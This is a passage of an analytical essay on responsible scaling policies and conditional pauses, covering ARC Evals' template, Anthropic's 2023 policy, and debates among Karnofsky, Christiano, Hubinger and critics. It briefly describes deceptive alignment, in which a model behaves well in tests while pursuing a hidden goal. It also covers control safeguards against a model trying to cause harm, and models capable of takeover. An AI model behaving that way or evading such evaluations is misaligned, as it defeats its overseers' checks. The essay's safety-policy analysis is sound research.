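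ARC Evals also toned down other claims. It had called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe. The revision said instead that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with "business as usual", and added its disclaimer that voluntary commitments would not be enough. ARC Evals had also written that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would recognise when scaling had become too dangerous and react appropriately. The revision said that an RSP should "ideally" show how likely the developer was to do so.

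ARC Evals explains in a footnote that it included the disclaimer because readers feared RSPs would be seen as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause. But the footnote mentions such a pause only with the condition "if it could be achieved globally and reliably", so it is unclear what ARC Evals thought of a pause that only some countries or companies joined.

"Broad appeal" is also a weaker claim than "middle ground". If two sides meet in the middle, each gives something up, and a policymaker might expect both to stop asking for more. A policy can have broad appeal if people on each side only prefer it to having no policy, so someone can support RSPs and still campaign for a moratorium.

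### What leading proponents thought would be safer

Karnofsky and Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind RSPs, both supported them but believed a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Karnofsky wrote that if it were all up to him, "the world would pause now". He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon on something like the current path.

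He had not wanted a pause a few years earlier, but by 2023 he found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better ways of using an existing model, would create a catastrophic risk. He also worried that if someone stole a model and its weights became widely available, other people might later find ways to make it more dangerous, so even training slightly larger models seemed to him to add to the risk.

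Karnofsky's ideal pause would also have reversed the usual rule of an RSP, under which a developer continues unless it finds signs of danger. Work would have restarted only when it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would have stopped again before the risk rose above that level. He thought the world might need to alternate between pauses and small advances for decades. Karnofsky's rule would not allow the developer in the worked example to continue after a clean test result, because the worried person still sees an 18% chance of danger.

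In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also from October 2023, Christiano wrote that he thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, and that a long, global and effectively enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce it further. But such a pause would have significant drawbacks and be politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option. He thought RSPs could bring most of the benefit and made sense to people with a wider range of beliefs.

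He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West that did not cover hardware. Like Belrose, he worried that it would lead to faster growth later and push development into places with weaker rules. He also thought the current risk was low enough that companies could defend continuing, provided they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk. This argument again depends on the quality of the tests.

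A commenter on Christiano's post argued that very good RSPs would in effect require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. An RSP could then lead to much the same outcome as a moratorium, but only if developers discovered the difficulty in time. Some critics accused proponents of hiding their real views, but by the end of October these two posts showed that neither man thought RSPs were the safest option imaginable. They supported RSPs largely because of what they thought other people would accept.

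### A compromise with only one side

Karnofsky described RSPs as a "robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine", but all three groups he hoped to bring in were less worried than he was. One critic replied that the strong opposition to RSPs had already disproved his claim, and that he should have said "people who are more optimistic than me". The critic added that, by the same logic, someone could call a global limit on computing power a compromise with everyone who disagreed, while counting only those who were more pessimistic.

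Another reader thought this was nitpicking, since the context made clear whom Karnofsky had in mind, but agreed that the critic's wording was more accurate. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution. He thought compromising with them was most likely to lead to progress, given the situation at the time.

Another critic doubted that compromise was appropriate at all. This critic said that Amodei put the chance of his technology causing a massive catastrophe or ending the human race at 10–25%, and compared seeking a middle ground on such a risk to negotiating with a would-be killer over how many limbs to lose. Karnofsky replied that neither he nor ARC Evals had assumed that compromise was best. He said that compromise counted in a policy's favour because it could unite more people, but did not settle whether the policy was good.

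Karnofsky's answer makes sense as political strategy, because companies and sceptical officials could block a pause and he needed to persuade them. But it largely concedes the point about the word "compromise". In the example, the sceptic gives up very little by accepting the rule, while the worried person accepts a 10% chance that the developer goes ahead with a dangerous model. A compromise that included the worried person might have required a much wider safety margin, or required developers to show that a model was safe before they trained a larger one. People who wanted a moratorium could still support RSPs as an improvement, but they had little reason to do so if they thought RSPs would make stronger measures less likely.

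### When the evidence arrived

The strategy also needed evidence that could persuade sceptics. In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky described the ideal test for bioweapons. Researchers would ask determined people without relevant expertise to produce and release a weapon, give some of them access to the AI model, and compare their success with a control group's. Nobody could run such an experiment safely, so he suggested substitutes, such as having participants carry out the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen, but even that would be slow and expensive. Most evaluations at the time used simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

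A simple test is easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but a model that does well might still be unable to. Karnofsky noted that a policy could allow for this by requiring safeguards when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is clearly present. This makes the rule safer, but it may then take effect before there is enough evidence to convince a sceptic.

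Something like this happened at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it had decided it could no longer argue convincingly that its models added little to the danger from such weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained the following February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that this was not strong evidence of high risk. The company supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

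Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence from its capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that this idea of building consensus "did not play out in practice", although it had some effect, and some companies introduced similar filters against bioweapons misuse. Anthropic's own uncertainty had left it with a weak case for action across the industry. The company was justifying a looser policy when it wrote this, so it had a reason to stress how unclear the evidence was. But the admission was also awkward, because it undercut one of Anthropic's original reasons for having an RSP.

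Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on its new policy, came to a similar conclusion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing significant risk, yet late enough for intensive campaigning to have a realistic chance of producing global action. He saw instead a "grey zone" in which a developer could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Like the alarm in the worked example, which convinces the worried person but not the sceptic, Anthropic's evidence was enough for a company already concerned about bioweapons to add safeguards, but not enough to build the wider agreement Karnofsky had hoped for.

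Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what to learn from this. One critic, who had favoured direct limits on AI in 2023, argued that there had been more political appetite for them than for conditional rules. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and that recent years were an even stronger argument against "pause now" movements. Another commenter told the critic, "your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine". It is hard to say which campaign would have done better with equal support. The critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had moved into plans based on evaluations and conditional commitments, though another commenter thought that was too high.

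## Whether a conditional pause is a pause

Karnofsky and Christiano supported RSPs but believed a well-enforced global pause would be safer. Hubinger made a bolder claim in the title of his October 2023 post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought people who wanted a pause should campaign for good RSPs, because a good RSP was a pause with its details specified.

His argument has four steps:

- Anyone who wants a pause, and not a permanent stop, presumably has some condition in mind for ending it.
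- Companies and governments can write that condition into an RSP.
- They will agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because they would rather give up value they might gain in future than value they already have.
- Once companies have such policies, governments can use them as the basis for binding rules.

Hubinger was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, since they were building public support for regulation. But he thought companies and governments did not know how to respond, because the campaigners were not clearly asking for any particular policy. He thought a company asked to "enact an RSP" would know what to do.

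### What a model can do and what it would do

Hubinger's plan depends on distinguishing two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, such as copying itself and running without human help. A safety evaluation tests in what circumstances the model would actually try, for example whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down. One commenter suggested renaming safety evaluations "propensity evaluations", because capability evaluations can also show that a model is safe. They do so when they show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

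Hubinger thought developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, given careful engineering and some fine-tuning. Nobody yet knew how to do the same for safety evaluations. A model might behave well in every test while secretly pursuing another goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment, so watching its behavior would not be enough. Hubinger thought testers would need to understand what was happening inside the model, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

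An RSP could start with capability evaluations. As long as these showed that a model could not take control from humans, the developer would mainly need safeguards against theft and misuse. For models that might be capable of a takeover, the policy would contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety evaluation should go. Researchers would add that evaluation once interpretability was good enough. If such models arrived before then, developers would have to stop scaling, and Hubinger expected them to respond by moving resources into interpretability.

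In November David Krueger, commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right*, disputed the claim that developers could already run reliable capability evaluations. He pointed out that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, such as having it write out its reasoning before it answers. A model may also be able to do much more when connected to other software. A developer testing a model before release therefore has to anticipate everything that later users might find ways to make it do.

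Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong. He replied that such techniques had so far added little compared with scaling, and that developers could test directly for abilities that would make the techniques more powerful, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. A developer could keep a model with that ability in-house, or give it only to partners whose tools the developer had tested. This would help with misuse by customers, but not if someone stole the weights. His point about small gains applied to the models of 2023, but Krueger worried that nobody could predict the next technique.

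Hubinger thought it mattered little which capabilities a developer tested, because he expected most dangerous ones to rise together. He thought developers could choose those that policymakers found most worrying. A commenter replied that the capabilities would stop rising together once developers had a reason to pass the tests, because they would suppress the tested capabilities and pay less attention to the rest. Hubinger had already partly addressed this in his post by proposing that developers keep checking whether the capabilities rose together. He also wanted evidence, for instance from an outside auditor, that developers were running the tests properly.

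Hubinger's plan in *RSPs are pauses done right* relied on evaluations that nobody had developed yet. One reader feared that people would fill the gap with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself", because under pressure for results this would be easier than admitting ignorance. Hubinger answered that anyone who describes how AI could go well has to assume that somebody will solve an unsolved problem. He called it extremely unfair to criticise him for that alone, but accepted that his plan would fail if nobody developed the evaluations.

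His answer addresses the charge of optimism but not the reader's fear. As long as the test is missing, developers have to stop, which is what a cautious person would want. The danger is that a company will too soon adopt a test that its model can pass.

A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that interpretability would soon be good enough and had more hope for "control", meaning safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to cause harm. The researcher thought control might keep the risk from roughly human-level systems down to 1–5% a year, a level they called barely acceptable. Evidence that control works could fill the gap, but it would be a much weaker guarantee than the one Hubinger had in mind.

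### Campaigners without a written ending

Some supporters of a pause had a condition for ending it. Karnofsky's ideal pause, for instance, would have lasted until it was clear how to advance with negligible risk. Others did not think they needed one. Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Hubinger's post, wrote that the demand was simply to stop building bigger AIs, and that people could work out later whether, when and how to restart. He said that AI companies not knowing how to respond was like fossil fuel companies claiming not to know what they could do about climate change.

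Another commenter wanted a pause to last until scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody could yet turn this condition into a benchmark, the commenter argued, so a pause had to remain vague for the time being. This is a good reply to Hubinger's complaint about vagueness, because the empty hole in his own plan also stands for a condition that nobody can state yet. But under his plan developers would keep training until a capability evaluation stopped them, while under the commenter's they would already have stopped.

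Hubinger had also claimed that nobody liked the six-month pause or was advocating it, but one commenter was "very much willing to defend" it. When Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it would last, and when it would end, the commenter admitted that the conditions for ending it might look much like RSPs, but still wanted a moratorium until there were RSPs that countries widely accepted. The commenter agreed with Hubinger that the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but said that nobody's intuition seemed reliable enough to put the chance below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power, and that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

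By this point the two largely agreed about how a pause should end but disagreed about when it should start, which Hubinger's argument does not settle. A policy needs separate conditions for stopping and resuming, and a campaigner who gets the resuming condition written into an RSP still has to accept that training continues until a model meets the stopping condition.

An RSP can come arbitrarily close to a moratorium if its trigger is low enough for existing models to reach. Hubinger made a similar point. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic for now, and said the best way to get one was still through RSPs, with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet. Colbourn said he might support that if RSPs caught on, but thought developers had already passed the point at which they should stop.

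One contributor to the September debate favoured a conditional pause and thought a cautious trigger could make the risk of stopping too late tiny. The contributor suggested pausing once an AI agent passed ten or more of ARC Evals' tasks, and expected a later pause to last longer because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. Another participant, who was willing to accept a conditional pause, replied that governments take years to negotiate treaties and so had to start before the evidence arrived.

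### The burden of proof

RSPs and a moratorium differ most when tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. A typical RSP allows the developer to continue in that case, while the kind of moratorium many campaigners wanted would require the developer to wait.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* that the important things about a pause were that it actually happened and that it stayed in place until someone had positively demonstrated that the risk was gone. He said the institute had called for a pause because developers were racing to run larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of any particular capability. He also warned against presuming that a pause under an RSP would be temporary, since it might not be possible to make the next generation of systems safe.

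Aguirre thought the March letter had asked for such a demonstration, but the letter set no condition for ending the pause. His comment therefore gave the kind of condition for resuming that Hubinger had asked for, but it also lent some support to Hubinger's complaint that campaigners had been vague.

In a podcast interview that October, Amodei said that Anthropic's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Adam Scholl quoted the remark in a comment on Hubinger's post and took it to mean that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little.

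Hubinger's plan falls between these positions. For models that might be capable of a takeover, he wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to show they understood the model well enough to know if anything was wrong with it, including problems their other tests might miss. For weaker models, developers would continue unless a test found a dangerous capability. Aguirre's objection is therefore less damaging to Hubinger's ideal policy than to a policy that relies on capability evaluations throughout, provided capability evaluations can detect when a model becomes capable of a takeover.

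Some commenters wanted to shift the burden of proof immediately, because a danger nobody had imagined could cause a catastrophe before any test detected it. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but replied that nobody could "move the burden of proof by fiat". Campaigners would first have to convince governments and companies, and he did not think the mere possibility of an unknown danger would persuade them. His argument is about politics and does not address whether Aguirre's standard would be safer if governments adopted it.

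Anthropic later moved towards this standard, but only as a recommendation. Its 2026 policy, which the Centre for the Governance of AI analyses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, recommends that, at certain capability thresholds, every frontier developer should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to work towards its recommendations for the industry, but does not commit to following them alone or unconditionally.

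### Who decides when the pause ends

Hubinger thought companies would find it easier to accept RSPs in 2023 because the strictest conditions would apply only to future, more powerful models. But a company may find its RSP hard to keep once a model reaches the threshold. By then, the company will have paid to train the model, customers may be waiting for it, and rivals may be close behind. Stopping could then cost more than it would have in 2023, because the industry is larger.

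Aguirre also argued that if a company pauses only until it believes things are safe, the competition that drives it to scale gives it a reason not to pause, or to resume as soon as possible if it does. Karnofsky had feared that a temporary government ban might end because of "superficially attractive but insufficient protective measures". A company that judges its own safeguards is at least as likely to make that mistake. Aguirre thought that if regulators or other outside bodies set the limits, developers should have to show those bodies that scaling was safe before continuing.

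Another solution would be for rivals to stop at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from GovAI dated two weeks before Hubinger's post, sets out how this might work:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
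4. The developers analyse the dangerous capabilities and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

If every leading developer joined, none would fall behind the others by pausing. But each would have to trust the rest to report bad results and to pause, and a developer that did not join would gain from everyone else's pause.

Karnofsky later said in an interview that RSPs had never been a promise to pause no matter what everyone else was doing. A commenter who quoted him under Hubinger's post thought Hubinger had blurred the difference between an RSP as a regulation and as a voluntary commitment. Karnofsky's description does not fit the first Anthropic policy very well, because under that policy other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose a catastrophic risk.

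### The tenfold estimate

Competition also matters for Christiano's estimate that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

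One commenter called the estimate "wild". The commenter argued that much depends on how difficult alignment is, and that the difficulty was somewhat unlikely to fall in the range where a normal amount of effort would make the difference. The commenter added that RSPs would probably delay development by a few years at most, even if the evaluations worked almost perfectly, and that some laboratories might not adopt them.

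Christiano replied that his estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, including export controls on countries that lagged behind. He had written in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation, because some developers would probably not adopt them and oversight would probably be inadequate. He was imagining political will similar to what a global moratorium would need, although he thought very good RSPs would require significantly less of it than a moratorium in 2023.

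He also expected a longer delay if alignment proved extremely difficult, and thought people could achieve a lot in that time. If safety concerns had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years, a high-effort response might involve about a thousand times as much work as a low-effort one, and AI systems used with extreme caution might add much more. Even if researchers could not solve the problem, he saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years, during which other technologies or new institutions could change the situation. The commenter initially doubted that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove more than about 5% of the risk, but later thought about 20% was reasonable.

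Christiano explained the tenfold figure as the chance of getting evidence of danger before a catastrophe, if implementation was very good. Standards would only need to identify more than 90% of unsafe systems. The commenter thought 90% was too low and pointed out that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause.

The estimate depends on what happens after the warning. If developers have a chance *d* of noticing a danger in time, and a chance *m* of then preventing the catastrophe, the share of the original risk that remains is 1 − *d* × *m*.

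| Chance of noticing the danger in time (*d*) | Chance of then preventing the catastrophe (*m*) | Share of the risk that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 22% | 80% | 1.25-fold |

The evaluations are equally good in every row, but most of the benefit disappears if people cannot solve the problem or keep the pause in place. Christiano agreed that almost all the risk came from failing to manage dangers after they appeared.

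The last row roughly matches the commenter's final estimate. Another reader had argued that national and international policies can have very large effects, citing Wikipedia figures showing that the rate of fatal accidents at work was about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. The reader did not know what caused the difference, but the commenter still raised their estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold.

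The tenfold estimate also leaves out some risks. Christiano had elsewhere given a 15% chance that humanity would go badly wrong in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. When a reader asked whether a very good RSP would reduce this risk tenfold too, he said he did not think an RSP could address it, and that very few AI policies would.

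The commenter who disputed Christiano's estimate had also forecast that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. In March 2026 the commenter added a note saying they no longer agreed with this forecast. They gave no new figure, so it is unclear whether they had moved closer to Christiano's view.

Christiano's estimate assumes regulation and far more international cooperation than existed in 2023, so it is little help in judging how much one company could reduce the risk by adopting an RSP on its own.

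### Voluntary and binding policies

Hubinger also wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory. He thought they would find it easy to step in once most companies had committed to safety standards, and that early successes would lead to later ones. In support, he quoted an essay's example of American presidents, whose influence tends to grow when they get laws passed. If campaigning works the same way, an RSP with a gap in it is a good start. But Karnofsky feared that society might agree to stop only once, in which case campaigners would not want to use that chance on a weak policy.

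Several readers thought Hubinger's title overstated his position. He replied that he was claiming RSPs were the most effective way he knew of to implement a pause, not that they were enough on their own or that pauses were bad. One reader pointed out that even the most effective known way might not work.

Looking back at the start of 2025, another reader found *RSPs are pauses done right* mostly reasonable but thought it left out an important point. Voluntary RSPs, the reader argued, were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they had reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The reader therefore thought it was wrong to say that "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right", but that the claim could be roughly right for RSPs backed by regulation, probably international.

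The reader still considered voluntary RSPs useful, at least if a company was open about when it would go ahead without reasonable safety. But the plan as a whole looked worse than in 2023. Most companies seemed unlikely to have a reasonable RSP soon, even Anthropic had not yet set out its requirements for ASL-4, and lasting regulation of American companies looked doubtful.

Hubinger replied that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as possible, since government action was the second step in his plan. The reader agreed that the emphasis was strong, but thought the post should have said directly that voluntary RSPs seemed unlikely to be enough. Hubinger's defence fairly describes his post, but the reader's point about voluntary RSPs matters more for judging the policies companies actually had, because the only RSP at the time of the post was Anthropic's, and it was voluntary.

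## What the first policies left undefined

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In some parts of the policy, Anthropic specified exactly what would make it stop, and in others it promised to decide later. Critics and defenders mostly agreed on what was missing, but disagreed about how much this mattered and whether officials would notice.

### The parts that were specific

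In October 2023 Christiano, whose ideas had shaped the policy, credited Anthropic with listing concrete test results that would move it to ASL-3, stating a security goal for that level, and requiring its board to approve a published definition of ASL-4 before the company scaled past ASL-3.

The test thresholds were most precise for autonomy, a model's ability to spread and gather resources without human help. Anthropic described five sample tasks that it expected would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a worm that would spread to poorly secured computers. In another, it had to retrain an open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

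This alarm is sensitive enough that a model can trigger it while failing most of its tries. If a model succeeds on only one try in ten, and the tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing a given task in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five tasks.

Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to set its warning threshold low enough that effective compute would have to grow a further sixfold before the model became dangerous. If the threshold is *W*, the danger begins at 6*W*. A model tested just below *W* would not trigger the warning, but the next test would come just below 4*W*, before the danger. The safety margin is reliable only if Anthropic can estimate where the danger begins, and it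 acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model could do.

Anthropic gave no pass mark for misuse. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. The company was still working with biosecurity experts on what to test. Even the five autonomy tasks were placeholders. Christiano called the evaluations extremely rough, although he thought it well over 90% likely that the threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. His praise for concrete results therefore applies much better to autonomy than to bioweapons, the risk that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

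### ASL-4 as a promise

Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3" and compared the approach to building an airplane while flying it. It initially guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major area, be able to survive and copy itself in the real world, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme.

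Anthropic's policy also sketched safeguards that would make stealing the model prohibitively costly, even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself. It suggested that developers should be able to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine their safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Anthropic warned that these ideas would probably change a lot.

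Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 was also ambiguous. A footnote explained that an ASL primarily meant a set of safety measures, so the definition should have included the safeguards. But in its detailed commitment, Anthropic promised only to define the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them before training an ASL-3 model. It could leave the safeguards undefined until a model came close to ASL-4, when it would stop training until they were in place. Anthropic could therefore keep the detailed promise without letting outsiders judge whether its future safeguards would be good enough.

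One critic wanted Anthropic to define the higher levels immediately. The critic thought that waiting suggested the company would pick the strictest requirements it could meet while still scaling, whether or not they were enough for safety. Hubinger replied that any requirement written in 2023 would be easy to game, because researchers had no good measure of how well they understood a model. Another reader suggested publishing tentative ASL-4 tests together with the best safety argument that existing science allowed, and explaining why that argument was inadequate. This seems better than waiting or pretending to know, because it would have given critics something to examine without requiring Anthropic to claim that the problem was solved.

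### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the policy named no real condition under which Anthropic would stop scaling. He saw the ASL-3 security requirements as a checklist that the company could complete whenever it wanted, whatever its models could do. He could not imagine a situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue but was unable to. He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which he said it would be misleading to call a commitment to a conditional pause.

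Hubinger called the objection false as worded. If a model reached ASL-3 before Anthropic's security was ready, the company would have to pause until it was. He conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, but thought a model that only just qualified as ASL-3 would pose little risk if the company did not deploy it. He also agreed that a lot depended on ASL-4, because until Anthropic defined it, ASL-3 had no upper limit and would eventually include models that might threaten humanity's survival.

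Another commenter defended the design, arguing that a conditional pause gives companies a reason to improve their security sooner. The pause is meant to end once the developer meets the standard, and a developer that meets it early need not pause at all. The commenter accepted that the ASL-4 part was an IOU. Wasil, a critic who works on AI policy, replied that if a standard is easy to meet, calling it a commitment to pause is too rosy, even if technically accurate. He became a little less sceptical when a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the security requirements would make Anthropic pause for at least a month.

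Habryka's objection is strong for training at ASL-3, where Anthropic could meet every requirement with enough effort, but weaker for deployment. Before releasing an ASL-3 model or using it internally, Anthropic had to have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it, and the experts had to fail. A model might not pass that test however much the company spent. Habryka accepted that the deployment rules were real, but thought little of the risk came from deployment. Only the ASL-4 sketch included a condition on training that Anthropic might be unable to satisfy, which was to make an affirmative case for safety.

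### The meaning of "unlikely", and who would check

Under the ASL-3 security goal, non-state attackers should be "unlikely" to be able to steal a model's weights, and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense". Anthropic gave no figure for either. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance over three years is 27%, compared with about 3% if it means 1% a year.

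Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, made a similar complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He objected that Anthropic had dismissed the risk of accidents as "unlikely" without defining the word, which he attributed to the lack of numerical risk thresholds. Wasil suggested a more exact security goal, under which no state could steal the model for less than a stated sum. An independent group would test this by simulating an attack. Christiano also wanted audits and simulated attacks, but said he knew of nobody who had yet worked out suitable ones.

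Anthropic also set no acceptable probability of a training run producing a model at the next ASL. Staff would forecast that probability before each run, but the forecasts were for information only. One reader asked whether a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase would produce an ASL-3 model was low enough to go ahead. A defender answered that the safety buffer dealt with this, and that more sensitive tests could make missed warnings as rare as anyone liked. Better tests would help, but someone would still have to decide what rate of missed warnings was acceptable.

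In most cases, Anthropic itself would run the evaluations and interpret the results. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Outside experts were helping to design the tests, and Anthropic said it would publish results where possible. Its security commitments included mandatory external reviews, but it proposed external audits of its evaluations only in the sketch for ASL-4.

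Anthropic could also overrule an alarm if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level of risk. It could then write a new test, amend the policy and resume training. Some procedure like this is necessary because tests do raise false alarms, but the company deciding whether an alarm was false would also be the one losing money from the delay. One forum critic pointed out this conflict of interest and added that hiring outsiders might not remove it, since a company could choose lenient or inexperienced ones. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* later admitted that the company's own testing was "likely incomplete" and said it wanted outside organisations to be able to assess its claims.

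The template from ARC Evals (later renamed METR) left many of the same choices to developers. ARC Evals phrased its five components as questions and offered sample wording, but each company had to decide which capabilities its safeguards could not handle and what improvements would be enough. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* thought even the definition of an RSP was too loose, because nobody would call a technical paper on scaling laws an RSP, yet such a paper roughly tried to answer the same questions. Scaling laws describe how models improve with more computing power.

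### The policy Wasil expected

Wasil had heard that Anthropic had made concrete commitments about when it would stop, but he was disappointed when he read them. He thought a good RSP would commit a company to running, say, five specific tests for ten specific dangerous capabilities, and would specify what happened after each result. In his hypothetical example, a score above 20 on one deception test would trigger a halt until the model scored below 10 on a second, more cautious test. He also thought the policy should name the safeguards that would follow an alarm, give evidence that the tests worked, and include a way to deal with rivals who ignored RSPs or published weak ones.

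In Anthropic's 22 pages, he found three main commitments:

- to run tests at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, without specifying exactly which tests;
- to have good security before building models that could help with threats such as bioweapons;
- to define ASL-4 once it had such models.

That is a little harsh, given the pass marks for the autonomy tasks, but it is a fair description of the misuse tests.

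A defender of the policy replied that nobody knew how to write the RSP Wasil wanted, because choosing the right tests and dealing with competitors were unsolved problems. Wasil agreed that it was hard, but thought he could write better commitments in a week or two with some advice. He admitted that Anthropic might find them too burdensome to adopt. He was more troubled by how proponents presented RSPs. He feared that officials would hear about the ideal policy and assume the published one had the same strengths. He thought they needed to hear that no company could yet write a good enough RSP.

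Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. In a statement for the Bletchley summit, Anthropic presented every ASL as an if-then commitment. That was a reasonable summary of ASL-3, but for ASL-4 the company had settled neither the condition nor the required response. Anthropic disclosed this in the full policy, but an official who relied on the summit statement would not have known.

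### Changing the rules, and the competitor clause

Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust. It had to publish a change before it took effect, but it did not promise a minimum period of notice or need consent from anyone outside the company. Christiano thought board approval would at least make any change deliberate, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight.

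Both ARC Evals and Anthropic also made exceptions for cases where someone else's recklessness made it too dangerous to keep to the rules. ARC Evals worried that if only cautious developers slowed down, incautious ones would move ahead as fast as they could, and RSPs might even increase the risk. The competitor clause was meant to address this worry, and Anthropic wrote a narrower exception.

| | ARC Evals' suggestion | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
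|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The developer believes that continued scaling by others poses an unacceptably high risk | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's scaling being likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI would help in the defence |
| What the developer must do first | Exhaust other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation | Consult government authorities |
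| What it may then do | Continue scaling in some scenarios, while working with authorities on immediate limits for everyone, itself included | Substantially loosen its restrictions |
| Whom it must tell | Employees, the board and state authorities | The public, as far as possible |

Campos counted this "white knight clause" among the three biggest failures of RSPs and said it "kills commitments". The name fits a company that breaks its own rule because it trusts itself more than its rivals. The criticism is strong because a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is likely to be when a rival is close behind. Under ARC Evals' wording, two companies that each considered the other reckless could both invoke the clause, and neither would stop. Each company would also judge for itself whether it had exhausted the alternatives.

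But a company could not use ARC Evals' clause without telling the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe and that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Few companies would want to say that to a government with the power to shut them down. The clause therefore weakens the promise to stop but leaves a strong duty to be honest, if developers adopt all its conditions and not just the permission to continue. Even Wasil thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

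Another critic proposed that each company publish separate policies for at least three situations, namely acting alone, acting under an agreement between laboratories, and acting under an international agreement. Readers could then have seen how much safety a company was giving up because of competition. The critic said that a company had made a mistake if its first policy was identical to its last. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought competition law made agreements between laboratories impossible unless the White House created an exemption. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes separate recommendations for the whole industry, which is close to the critic's idea.

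In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". His account fits ARC Evals' template better than Anthropic's first policy, which made an exception for an imminent global catastrophe but not simply for a rival with lower standards. A forum commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said at most that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, and never that the policy depended on other companies adopting one.

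### The ASL-4 promise up to 2025

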